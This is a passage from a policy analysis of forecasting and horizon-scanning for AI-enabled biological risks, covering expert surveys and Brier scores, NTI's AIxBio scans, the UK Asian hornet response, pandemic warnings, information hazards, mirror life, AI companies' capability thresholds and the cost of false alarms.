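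That 1.25% is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% for the written test. The difference is small and may be noise, but enabling half of non-experts to make a virus would be a far greater change than doing well on an exam, so experts who weighed each scenario carefully should have given the practical one a much higher figure. It is therefore unwise to treat either number as precise.

The later survey gives more reason to doubt that such conditional forecasts predict what people will believe once the condition is met. AI had already met the condition by then, but the median forecaster in the 2026 study still put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, not 1.5%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them,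 and the median fell to 0.2%.

This does not prove that experts failed to follow their own reasoning, because the 2026 panel had a different mix of people, including many more superforecasters. Organisers could test whether experts do so by asking the same people for new estimates as soon as a condition is met, and asking anyone whose estimate has not changed to explain why.

AI systems could make such updates much more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading models regularly estimate catastrophic risks, including human-caused epidemics. On 10 September, their median estimate was a 0.47% chance that, by 2030, AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Their risk estimates rose by a factor of 1.42 when the models assumed faster AI progress over six months, at the 75th percentile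 of their own forecasts of that progress.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Such questions are hard to check because most conditions are never met, and when one is met, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

### Why the Brier score says little about rare events

A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In the 2022 tournament, for example, domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. AI succeeded, so a forecast of 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95, which is worse.

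The score is useful here because the two possible outcomes would have produced very different results. An event with less than a 1% chance each year doesn't happen in almost every year, so the outcome is nearly always the same. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance each year, another gives it 1.5%, and 1.5% is correct.

| Forecast | Score in a year without an epidemic | Score in a year with one |
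|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 |

The forecaster who said 0.3% gets the better score in every year without an epidemic. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is a 74% chance of no epidemic in 20 years, which would leave the less accurate forecaster ahead. The chance of at least one epidemic would reach 50% only after about 46 years. A single epidemic would affect the scores as much as 110 years without one and put the more accurate forecaster ahead, but by then the scores would be too late to help anyone who had needed to choose between the two forecasts.

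A forecaster who always gave an epidemic a 0% chance would have a perfect score until one happened. The 2022 tournament had a mild version of this problem. A simple rule that predicted no change scored better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Changing the scoring formula would not solve this, because there would still be too few epidemics to learn from.

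Organisers can instead score people on more frequent events, such as benchmark results, prices and trials, but it is not clear how well success on these predicts accuracy on rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. The 15 people who best forecast the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and their estimates ranged widely. AI models' forecasts of rare events also differ. On the institute's dashboard, their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

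### Choosing a panel for different questions

There is still good reason to consult biologists as well as superforecasters. Virologists may know of developments that no generalist would think to ask about, even if they are poor at predicting how many beginners will succeed. It makes sense to ask them to suggest issues and explain what could go wrong in a laboratory, and then to average their probabilities with those of other people. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's.

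A panel on AI and biology also needs people who follow AI closely. For its 2025 study, the institute recruited experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, then asked them to predict when advances in AI would occur. Some had attended workshops on AI and biology, but attending workshops is not the same as building or testing models. The 2022 results suggest that AI specialists would still have been too cautious, though less so than superforecasters.

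Organisers should ask separately when a model will reach a given benchmark score, how much a person would gain from using the model, and how that would affect the risk of serious harm, because someone can be good at forecasting one of these and bad at another. For benchmark dates, they should also show the panel a simple extrapolation of the recent trend. In 2022, that method beat individual forecasters, and the median of their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it.

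AI forecasters could cheaply supply another set of estimates, but adding as many as possible would be a mistake. Past accuracy is a better reason to include one than variety alone. In the contest reported by Wilson, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the team of the ten best did.

Finally, somebody has to watch for events that would make the panel's answers out of date. The organisers can name these events in advance, such as a model passing a particular test or new results from a laboratory trial, and ask the panel to rescore the affected issues within a few weeks. In 2025, a panel that waited for its next annual meeting could have relied for most of a year on estimates based on the belief that AI was still far from matching the virologists.

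## What scans of AI and biology have found so far

NTI publishes the main public series of scans devoted to AI and biology. It plans a new edition every six months and has published two, the first in March 2026 and the second around May, both by Nikki Teran of the firm Emerging Technology Solutions. On that schedule, a third was due by November at the latest, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

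### Interviews instead of scores

Each edition combines a review of papers, preprints, model evaluations and company reports with the views of about 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy (21 for the first edition). A working group of the AIxBio Global Forum, which oversees the series, then comments on the draft and points out gaps. NTI invites earlier participants back and recruits new ones.

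| Step | NTI's series | A scored scan, such as the 2020 bioengineering scan |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | The author reads the literature and consults experts | Each participant submits two to five issues |
| Judging them | The author weighs up what the experts said | Everyone scores privately, before and after discussion |
| Discussion | A working group comments on the draft | The panel debates each shortlisted issue |
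| Choosing what to publish | No stated rule | Highest average scores |
| Showing disagreement | A few paragraphs of description | Every anonymous score sheet |

Interviews provide detail that a panel would struggle to get by debating each issue for ten minutes. People who work with the tools every day also know about developments long before anyone writes a paper about them. In the spring edition, Teran reports that AI companies' safeguards often interfere with legitimate research. Some experts had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect LLMs to outside biological tools.

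Interviewing is also fast, and the first edition came out within a few months of the interviews. By contrast, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used a scored procedure to study military uses of AI. Its panel met in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but the results didn't appear until December 2025. Scoring can't explain most of that delay, since the 2020 bioengineering scan came out about seven months after its workshop and its participants needed only three weeks to score the long list. NTI could probably add a round of anonymous scoring and still keep to six months.

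Without scores, nobody can check how the author got from the interviews to the findings. Another author might have interviewed the same 21 people and chosen different trends. Scored panels can also produce very different lists, as the two bioengineering scans did, but a reader can recalculate the result from the scores.

The bigger loss is that readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The first edition has a section on open questions, but Teran doesn't say how many experts took each side, so a split of 11 to 10 would look the same as one of 20 to 1. One question was whether progress depends more on better data or on better algorithms, and some experts argued that the existing data were enough for a sufficiently clever model. Elsewhere, the edition treats data as a bottleneck without qualification. NTI's announcement of the edition listed the data bottleneck as one of three key findings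 and didn't mention the dispute, which would have been harder to leave out if the experts had taken a simple vote.

### What the two editions found

The first edition described LLMs that answered virology questions better than specialists, and genome models that were beginning to design working viruses. In Teran's example, 16 of 302 AI-generated versions of a virus that infects bacteria were viable. Powerful tools also spread quickly. An open-source competitor to DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 appeared six months after the original, with comparable abilities, and was trained with a quarter of the computing. Laboratory robots were further behind, and usually needed a person's help even in advanced laboratories.

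Besides data, the experts disagreed about genome language models, which some thought revolutionary and others underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether large general-purpose biology models would overtake specialised ones, and whether AI companies would maintain voluntary safety measures under commercial and political pressure.

The second edition reported steady, incremental progress. A new protein design tool, RFdiffusion3, combined several specialised models and ran about ten times as fast as its predecessor. General-purpose DNA models still did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity. This is some evidence on one of the earlier disputes, although Teran notes that further training might close the gap. AI companies were investing heavily in biology, and more of the best data and models were becoming private.

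The second edition also called a US Senate bill the most significant policy development of the period. The bill, introduced in February 2026, would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. It may be that important, but Teran acknowledges that it builds on years of advocacy by NTI and its partners, so NTI is not a neutral judge.

Most of these findings would be familiar to people in the field. NTI wants to give policymakers a shared baseline, so it has no reason to apply a strict novelty rule. The closest thing to a weak signal in either edition is the observation that scientists mostly use LLMs to talk through ideas and improve their questions, rather than having them run research autonomously. Using LLMs this way could speed up research considerably, but a benchmark that tests agents working alone would not detect the effect.

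### Checking the near-term predictions

The first edition made six main predictions for the next 6 to 18 months. That period ends around mid-2027 if counted from the interviews, or in September 2027 if counted from publication, so it is too early to call any prediction wrong. The verdicts below are informal and date from December 2026.

| Prediction | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents get much better at using biological tools, especially for data analysis | In April 2026 OpenAI offered a biology model with a plugin for more than 50 scientific tools and data sources | Happened |
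| Commercial biology tools become easier to use in ordinary language | More companies offer design services online, and "AI scientist" chatbots have multiplied | Happened |
| New protein and genome models need less laboratory testing | New models have appeared, but it is unclear how much testing they save | Partly happened |
| More people use tools that design proteins to bind to a chosen target | Better tools are freely available, but the scans give no figures for their use | Cannot be judged |
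| Automated laboratories spread and move "towards" rooms without people | AI has directed large robotic experiments, but cloud labs still handled only specific workflows in spring | Cannot be judged |
| Systems emerge that make, test and refine proteins or genomes automatically | Depends on what counts as such a system | Cannot be judged |

The two clearly successful predictions are both about software, and neither was bold. Anthropic had already released connections between its Claude models and life-science software in late 2025, around the time of the interviews. The size of the improvement is less certain. Teran reports that OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, beat its general model, GPT-5.4, on only six of the 11 tasks in one benchmark.

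The prediction was that genome models would become more reliable. The first edition had already described AI-designed viruses, of which about 5% worked. Guerra (2026) wrote in September, in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, that scientists had recently shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. Since that had been done before the first edition, only a success rate that can be compared with the earlier 5% could show whether the models have improved.

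The second edition's near-term predictions were even more likely to come true. Teran expected LLMs with more advanced biological abilities, more generations of protein and genome models, and closer links between AI agents and laboratories. The first prediction came true within weeks.

The second edition linked the prospects for US–Chinese biosecurity cooperation to a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi on 14–15 May. Teran later interpreted remarks by the US Treasury secretary as a sign that official talks were possible. On 24 September, when the two presidents met again, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons, so the May meeting had evidently not filled it.

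The longer predictions cover two to five years, so the earliest fall due in late 2027. In the first edition, Teran expected LLMs to run biological workflows at least as well as human experts. Researchers would be able to specify a biological function and leave an AI system to design and make something that performed it. Models would also seek out the experimental data they lacked. The second edition most emphasized "lab-in-the-loop" models, which design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous automated cycle. Teran warns that these might produce rapid, compounding gains and remove the need for human laboratory expertise.

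### A prediction with two dates

Both editions cover automated design and testing, but they give different dates. The first put "closed-loop discovery systems" 6 to 18 months away, while the second put lab-in-the-loop models two to five years away. These may be different technologies, since lab-in-the-loop models are also retrained after each round. But when Teran announced the second edition, the announcement put closed-loop systems with compounding gains in "the coming months", while the edition itself put those gains two to five years away, so a minister who read both would not know whether to prepare for 2026 or 2031.

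It is also unclear what would count as fulfilling the prediction. The robotic protein-design system that researchers reported in 2024 arguably did so before the prediction was made. The experiments by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks also formed a loop, but they improved the process for making a protein rather than the protein itself, so it is debatable whether they count.

A testable version might read: "By 30 September 2027, at least three unconnected organisations will have published results from systems that each completed five or more consecutive rounds of designing, making, testing and redesigning proteins for medical or industrial use." It would need the following resolution criteria:

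- No person chose the designs or handled the samples between rounds.
- Changing only the reaction conditions does not count.
- Papers, preprints and company technical reports count if they state how often people intervened, but press releases do not.
- Two judges who took no part in the scan decide, and a third settles any disagreement.
- If fewer than three systems qualify by the deadline, the prediction was wrong.

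A second statement, with a later date, could also require the AI model to retrain after every round. Each expert could then give a probability for each statement. The scans use words such as "likely" and give no probabilities. Teran's *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security* compares the scan to a weather forecast, but weather forecasters give a chance of rain and find out the next day whether it rained.

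### How old the evidence is when people read it

The interviews for the second edition ended on 1 April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a week later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Teran added a long postscript headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities", but didn't change the introduction, which still described progress as steady and incremental.

The step-change reported in the postscript was mainly in cybersecurity, and Teran describes the gains on biological benchmarks only as "meaningful", so the postscript does not show that the experts had misjudged biology. The most impressive gain was on a new bioinformatics test, where Mythos solved 30% of the problems that had defeated a panel of human experts. Still, the interviewed experts had expected steady improvement for the next 6 to 18 months, and within weeks the same document included a warning that a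 sudden leap in biological reasoning could follow the one in cybersecurity.

The age of the interviews when someone reads a scan has two parts:

age when read = time from the last interview to publication + time from publication to reading

NTI announced the edition after the May summit, when the interviews were already more than six weeks old. Teran notes that OpenAI was releasing a new model in its GPT-5 family roughly every six weeks, so the evidence was already a full release behind when the edition was announced. The next table is based on three assumptions: this pace continues, editions come out on time, and readers arrive at an even rate between editions.

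| Schedule | Average age when read | Greatest age | Releases the average reader has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 26 weeks, 6 weeks after the interviews | 19 weeks | 32 weeks | About 3 |
| Every 26 weeks, 1 week after | 14 weeks | 27 weeks | About 2 |
| Every 13 weeks, 6 weeks after | 12.5 weeks | 19 weeks | About 2 |
| Every 13 weeks, 1 week after | 7.5 weeks | 14 weeks | About 1 |

The evidence has aged further because no third edition has replaced the second. By early December 2026 the interviews were 35 weeks old, long enough for one company alone to make nearly six releases at that pace.

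Some of the evidence was already old when the interviews began. The Active Site trial, the second edition's best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory, used models that were most of a year old by then.

### Updating a scan when something happens

Publishing more often would help, but even a quarterly scan with a one-week delay would usually be a release behind (see table), and it would take far more of the experts' time. It would be better to keep the six-monthly edition and add a short update whenever an important event occurs.

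Useful triggers for an update would be a company raising its own assessment of a model's biological risk, a company withholding a model, or a trial that contradicts an earlier one. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos generally, for example, would have triggered an update at once. A new model alone should not be enough, because releases are frequent and most models are only slightly better than the last. One family with a release every six weeks produces nearly nine a year, and three companies at that pace would produce one every two weeks.

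The update only needs to list the findings that have changed, and it should appear at the top of the scan instead of the end. NTI could email a dozen questions to its returning experts and publish the range of answers within two weeks.

This approach gives AI companies some influence over the agenda, because many of the triggers would be their own announcements, backed at first by their own tests. It would also miss any change the organisers had not thought to list as a trigger, which is a good reason to keep the full search every six months.

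An easier improvement would be to give each finding its own review date. The second edition's findings on scarce data and inflexible cloud labs may well hold for a year, but its statements about the abilities of the latest LLMs needed revising before publication.

### Which other exercises are scans

A scan has to search openly for candidates. Of the other recent exercises on AI and biology considered here, only the one by Hereth and colleagues clearly did so. It covered the use of AI to enhance soldiers rather than biological threats. Following the IDEA protocol, 33 participants from eight countries submitted issues, which the organisers merged into a list of 62. The final 12 included the risk that an enemy could hack soldiers' brain implants and the pressure on soldiers to accept enhancements. Consent, identity and responsibility come up repeatedly, as might be expected from a group in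 which 26 of the 33 worked in the humanities or social sciences.

Hereth and colleagues published every anonymous score sheet, and NTI's series has no equivalent. But by their account, workshop participants agreed on the 12 issues as a group before ranking them privately for a second time. If so, the second round of private scoring did not affect which issues made the list.

*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of AI-enabled biological threats. The team interviewed 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland in February 2024, then ran two rounds of surveys and two workshops. This was a Delphi study but not really a scan, because the team chose eight topics in advance and the experts mostly rated items within them. The team also decided not to recruit specialists in AI or the other technologies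 it asked about. The experts rated the scientific community's ability to spot worrying advances as low to moderate, which is an argument for scanning.

The study's great advantage over NTI's is that it shows where the experts disagreed. However, its most lenient category of agreement is little evidence that they agreed. Sabra and colleagues recorded a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75% of answers fell within three neighbouring points on a scale, and most of their scales had only five points. If 12 people picked answers at random, they would reach at least that level of agreement about 54% of the time. The strong version, which allows only two neighbouring points, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The first survey also had 131 items and was designed to take 15 to 20 minutes, or at most about nine seconds per item.

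*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts. It prioritized the risks of AI in general rather than searching for new developments in biology.

Two workshops described in 2026 were discussions, though one was unusually well structured. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) asked small groups to imagine AI tools that monitor samples for any disease-causing organism. The groups spent about an hour on each of three questions: what the tools could do, how someone might misuse them, and how a government could deploy them safely. They concluded that the tools would be of little use for designing a biological weapon and would complicate an attacker's work. Tampering that destroyed confidence in the monitoring system seemed a more realistic danger, and one group suggested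 phoning the laboratory to confirm any alarming result.

An exercise like this would be a good way to examine an issue that a scan has already flagged, since the participants overturned a common assumption in a single day. It can't find new issues outside its chosen technology. Batalis and colleagues do not give the date of the exercise, so readers can't tell which AI models the participants had in mind.

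The other workshop took place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, on 18–19 March 2026. In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise the workshop's panel discussions and write that AI and biology had gone from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. Their description is good evidence of how much attention the subject now gets, but not of how far the technology has advanced.

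Their summary also shows that, without a vote, it can be hard to tell whether participants disagreed. One of the key takeaways is that "technical barriers seem low", yet the panel on terrorism thought that making a usable biological weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. They may refer to different kinds of attacker, or they may come from people who disagreed. According to an NTI edition whose interviews ended two weeks later, automation might remove the need for laboratory expertise within two to five years. The Livermore participants might have replied that laboratory work is only one of the obstacles. Anonymous answers from both groups to the same precise question would have shown whether they disagreed.

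## Publishing a warning and getting it acted on

A horizon-scanning panel has no power to inspect cargo, fund a vaccine or delay an AI model, so its warnings are useful only if they reach someone who has such powers, knows how much evidence would justify using them, and can find the money. Many correct warnings fail because they don't reach such a person.

### The Asian hornet in Britain

The Asian hornet hunts honeybees and other pollinators. In 2013, British experts included it in a list of threatening species. Roy and colleagues recount that the authorities then put it on a national alert list, set up monitoring and asked the public to look out for it. The first hornets appeared in Gloucestershire in 2016.

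The officials who use these lists work closely with the people who write them. The environment ministry, Defra, paid for experts to repeat the scan in March 2025. Defra and the government's Non-Native Species Secretariat sent observers to the workshop.

Defra's *Pest-Specific Contingency Plan* (2023) sets out in advance who must act, and on what evidence.

| Evidence | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
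| A report with a clear photograph or other strong evidence | UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology | Passes it to the National Bee Unit within one working day |
| A credible sighting | The nearest bee inspectors | Visit the site, and search within 500 metres if they find no insects or nest there |
| A confirmed hornet | Senior officials | Meet within 24 hours to agree a strategy |
| Too many outbreaks to eradicate | Defra and the Welsh Government | Switch to long-term management |

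The early steps require little evidence because they take little effort. If an inspector drives out and finds a native hornet, the government has lost a day of the inspector's time.

The hornet response has no budget of its own, according to Creagh (2025) in *Hornets*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. The National Bee Unit pays for it from the general funding of its parent body, the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), though the unit received extra money for trapping in spring 2024. In another answer, Creagh said Defra had not set up dedicated teams because inspectors often find a nest within a day of the first report.

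### What the list did and what the response did

Marris, Brown and Cuthbertson (2011) had already assessed the hornet two years before the 2013 panel, in *Non-native Species Risk Assessment for Vespa velutina nigrithorax, The Asian hornet*. By 2011 it had reached at least 39 French départements, and they identified seven ways it could get to Britain. The panel's list may have helped officials choose the hornet over dozens of other species, but the government's bee specialists would probably have prepared for it anyway.

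Inspectors destroyed all 270 nests confirmed between 2016 and the end of 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Bee Health Improvement Partnership (BHIP) Annual Report 2025*.

In *Predicting the spatio-temporal dynamics of biological invasions*, Hassall, Purse and colleagues (2025) used the hornet's spread in France, Italy and Spain to simulate how it would have spread in the UK without this eradication work. They estimated that hornets would have occupied 14–52% of suitable UK sites by 2020 and 44–66% by 2026. The hornets had not in fact spread across the country.

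The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. In Belgium, where early containment failed, the same model predicted that hornets would occupy 73–96% of suitable sites by 2020, but records showed them in only 22–27%. Hassall and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the Belgian containment effort, but the model may also overestimate how fast hornets spread. Helen Roy, who led the 2013 scan, co-wrote the paper, so the evaluation isn't independent. Still, even if the UK forecast for 2020 was four times too high, hornets would have occupied roughly 4–13% of suitable sites without eradication.

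The success may not last. In 2024 genetic tests showed that three queens trapped in Sussex were the offspring of a nest that inspectors had destroyed the previous November. Farming News' *DEFRA in the media* describes this as the first evidence of hornets surviving a British winter. Inspectors confirmed 161 nests in 2025, about 60% of the ten-year total. Defra still saw "no strong evidence of establishment", in a statement that Barnsley Beekeepers reposted. By 23 July 2026 inspectors had identified 16 nests, and the rate of sightings was about the same as in 2025, according to BALI's *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged hornets* (2026).

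APHA's *Every sighting matters!* (2026) warns of a tipping point beyond which there are more Asian hornet nests than inspectors can trace. Jersey, about 14 miles from France, may have passed it. *Jersey "losing the war" against Asian hornets* (Jeune, 2026) reports that searchers there had found around 690 nests by mid-September.

The British response also depends on volunteers. The National Bee Unit (2026) listed 34 sightings and nests up to 26 June, all reported by beekeepers or other members of the public. APHA worries that hornets could become established unnoticed in thinly populated parts of Wales. The problem is worse for AI and biology because the public won't come across a capability shift by chance, so somebody has to be paid to test for it.

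A plan for one species doesn't ensure that the next will get one in time. According to Saccone (2026), in *Securing the future for UK pollinators*, a cross-party group of parliamentarians called in November 2026 for a "time-bound process" for government decisions on high-risk species. The hornet plan requires inspectors and officials to act within a day or so, but ministers apparently have no deadline for deciding whether a newly listed species needs such a plan.

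### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics. In September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published a report on the world's readiness. *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, as quoted in The Independent's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions*.

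The board had also reviewed the recommendations made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak. Governments had implemented many of them poorly or not at all, according to HPN Online's *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019). The board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect". It could only make more recommendations, and governments did not have to respond to them.

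In 2016 Britain tested its readiness in an emergency exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that a public inquiry later found the government had learnt no lessons from the exercise. Officials had put much of the follow-up work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

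*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), which presents the inquiry's first findings, includes at least five diagrams of the bodies responsible for preparedness in England, Scotland and Wales. With so many organisations involved, each could assume that another was dealing with the problem. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable made a similar complaint about AI and biology, describing fragmented responsibility and a lack of champions.

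Britain had prepared for a pandemic, but it was the "wrong" one, according to the inquiry, which is quoted in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Britain's plans were for influenza and focused on coping with illness and death rather than on stopping the spread. A panel that names one disease or one AI model can encourage the same mistake, so it should also say which other cases the warning covers.

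Earlier warnings had some effect when someone received money and a clear job. Governments and foundations set up the vaccine fund CEPI in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic. Before COVID-19, CEPI was already funding work at Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind COVID-19.

The hornet officials had an easier task than pandemic planners. They needed a few dozen people and a van, while pandemic preparation costs billions and involves most of government. Hornets also turn up every year, which reminds people why the programme exists. Scans of AI and biology will often resemble the pandemic case, with large costs and long quiet periods. A modest remedy would be to send each finding to one named official, who must reply publicly within 60 days with a first step or a reason for doing nothing.

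### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for harm that can follow from spreading true information. A public list of biological threats could give an attacker ideas, as warnings about biological weapons have done at least once. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote that he and his associates had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The warnings helped to start al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme, which came to little.

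A ranked list can be more dangerous than the facts it contains. Each fact may already be public, but the panel has picked out the important ones and put them in order.

Secrecy has its own dangers. In 2003 the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq partly with secret intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Much of it came from a single informant, who later admitted to lying. Outside scientists could not examine the evidence until after the invasion.

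Organisers who don't want to publish everything have three main options.

| Option | How it works | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | Everyone learns what has changed and who should act, but not the technical details | Officials may find it too vague to act on, and evaluators may be unable to score it |
| Two versions | The public gets the findings and vetted readers get the evidence | Somebody must choose and vet the readers, outsiders must trust the summary, and the full version can leak |
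| Restricted review | A few specialists and officials decide whether to publish anything | Nobody else can catch a mistake, useful people never hear of the danger, and the review takes time |

The case for openness is that far more people want to prevent an attack than to carry one out, and organisers can't know in advance who will have the best idea for a defence. Public warnings also make it harder for ministers to do nothing. But organisers can't take back a dangerous detail once they have published it, whereas they can always add details to a cautious summary later.

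General wording seems the best default for scans of AI and biology, with a second version containing the evidence if officials need it. Editors can check each sentence and, with little loss, cut details that wouldn't change what a health minister or laboratory director does. Restricted review makes more sense when a finding could help someone do harm immediately and no defence is ready. It shouldn't be routine, especially since scans like NTI's already reach readers late.

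Organisers can also keep a version private and still allow it to be evaluated later. On publication day, they can post a digital fingerprint of the private version, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When they release the text years later, anybody can use the code to confirm that it is the original.

### The mirror-life warning

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. Mirror life would use the opposite forms, though nobody has made such an organism.

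In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund such work, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

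The group wanted a broad discussion while there was still time to prevent the danger, and many of the people it needed to reach were other scientists. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before she stopped. A secret warning to governments could easily have missed a laboratory like hers. The group also thought that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would take a large effort to create, so a would-be attacker could do little with the warning in the meantime.

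Scientists discussed mirror-image organisms at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists fear that restrictions meant for whole organisms will be extended to their work on these molecules.

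No formal horizon scan seems to have listed mirror life before the warning. Neither the 2017 nor the 2020 bioengineering list has an entry on it, although the journalist John Bohannon had written about the danger in *Wired* in 2010. The panels either missed it or thought it too remote. A long investigation of one question by specialists in several fields changed people's minds. A panel with ten minutes per issue can't carry out that kind of investigation, but it could have raised the question years earlier.

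The group's reasons for publishing apply less well to an AI tool that is already available. If anyone can download it, a detailed public warning may reach a malicious user before defences are ready.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Some AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. As with the hornet plan, the companies decide in advance what evidence should trigger action, before anyone is under pressure to ignore it.

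Anthropic's biology threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied the corresponding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, including filters on dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. In a small planning trial, people who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

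In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology. A model at that level can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the label as a precaution.

Waiting for proof would have been a poor policy. Laboratory trials lag behind new models, and no one can ethically test whether a novice would succeed with a real weapon. Unneeded safeguards inconvenience some researchers, but a company can loosen them within weeks, whereas it can't undo an epidemic.

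On balance, both companies were right to act when they did. The precaution may have been premature, since the Active Site trial later found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period. But the trial was small, its results came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide, and both companies' later models gave them more cause for concern.

The thresholds' main weakness is that each company writes its own, judges whether it has reached them and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. It still applies its separate thresholds for known and new weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

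Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the companies still set their own thresholds. A horizon scan could supply outside evidence that a model is close to a threshold, or that the threshold no longer measures the right thing.

### The cost of false alarms

The US government's BioWatch programme monitors the air in cities for biological attacks. Naturally occurring microbes have often set it off, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that these false positives undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response.

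Acting on a false alarm can also do direct harm. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine influenza, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people, and the government halted the programme within three months.

Restrictions can also hamper research. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS over safety concerns. Within about two months it had to exempt several projects, including work on MERS that could help develop treatments. Biologists now complain that AI companies' safeguards are hampering their research as well.

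The best evidence that false alarms weaken later warnings comes from tornado warnings. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm rates, after allowing for other differences. Experts reading a scan may react differently from families deciding whether to shelter, but officials also get tired of warnings.

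Officials can avoid many of these costs by checking each warning before acting. The next table shows the cost with and without this check for the earlier example, in which a scan flagged 297 of 1,000 candidates and a second team cut the list to about 99. It assumes that a full response costs £1 million and a check costs £20,000.

| | Respond to every warning | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | £0 | £6 million |
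| Cost of responses | £297 million | £99 million |
| **Total cost** | **£297 million** | **£105 million** |
| Real threats that get a response | 43 | About 30 |

Checking saves £192 million but leaves about 13 more real threats without a response. It is therefore the better choice only if responding to each missed threat would have prevented less than about £15 million of damage. That might be true of an unnecessary software tool but not of an epidemic, so it can be sensible to act on a possible epidemic before the evidence is conclusive.

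When a warning fails the check, officials can still take cheap, reversible steps, such as testing the next AI model or asking suppliers whether they have seen unusual orders, and save expensive measures for stronger evidence.

Organisers should also say publicly when a danger has receded, because a list that only grows will lose its readers' attention. The British species panel did this with the American bullfrog. It gave the bullfrog the maximum score for likelihood of arrival in 2019, then lowered the score in 2025 after an EU-wide ban on sales. The bullfrog is no longer in the top 20, though it remains on the full list of 145.
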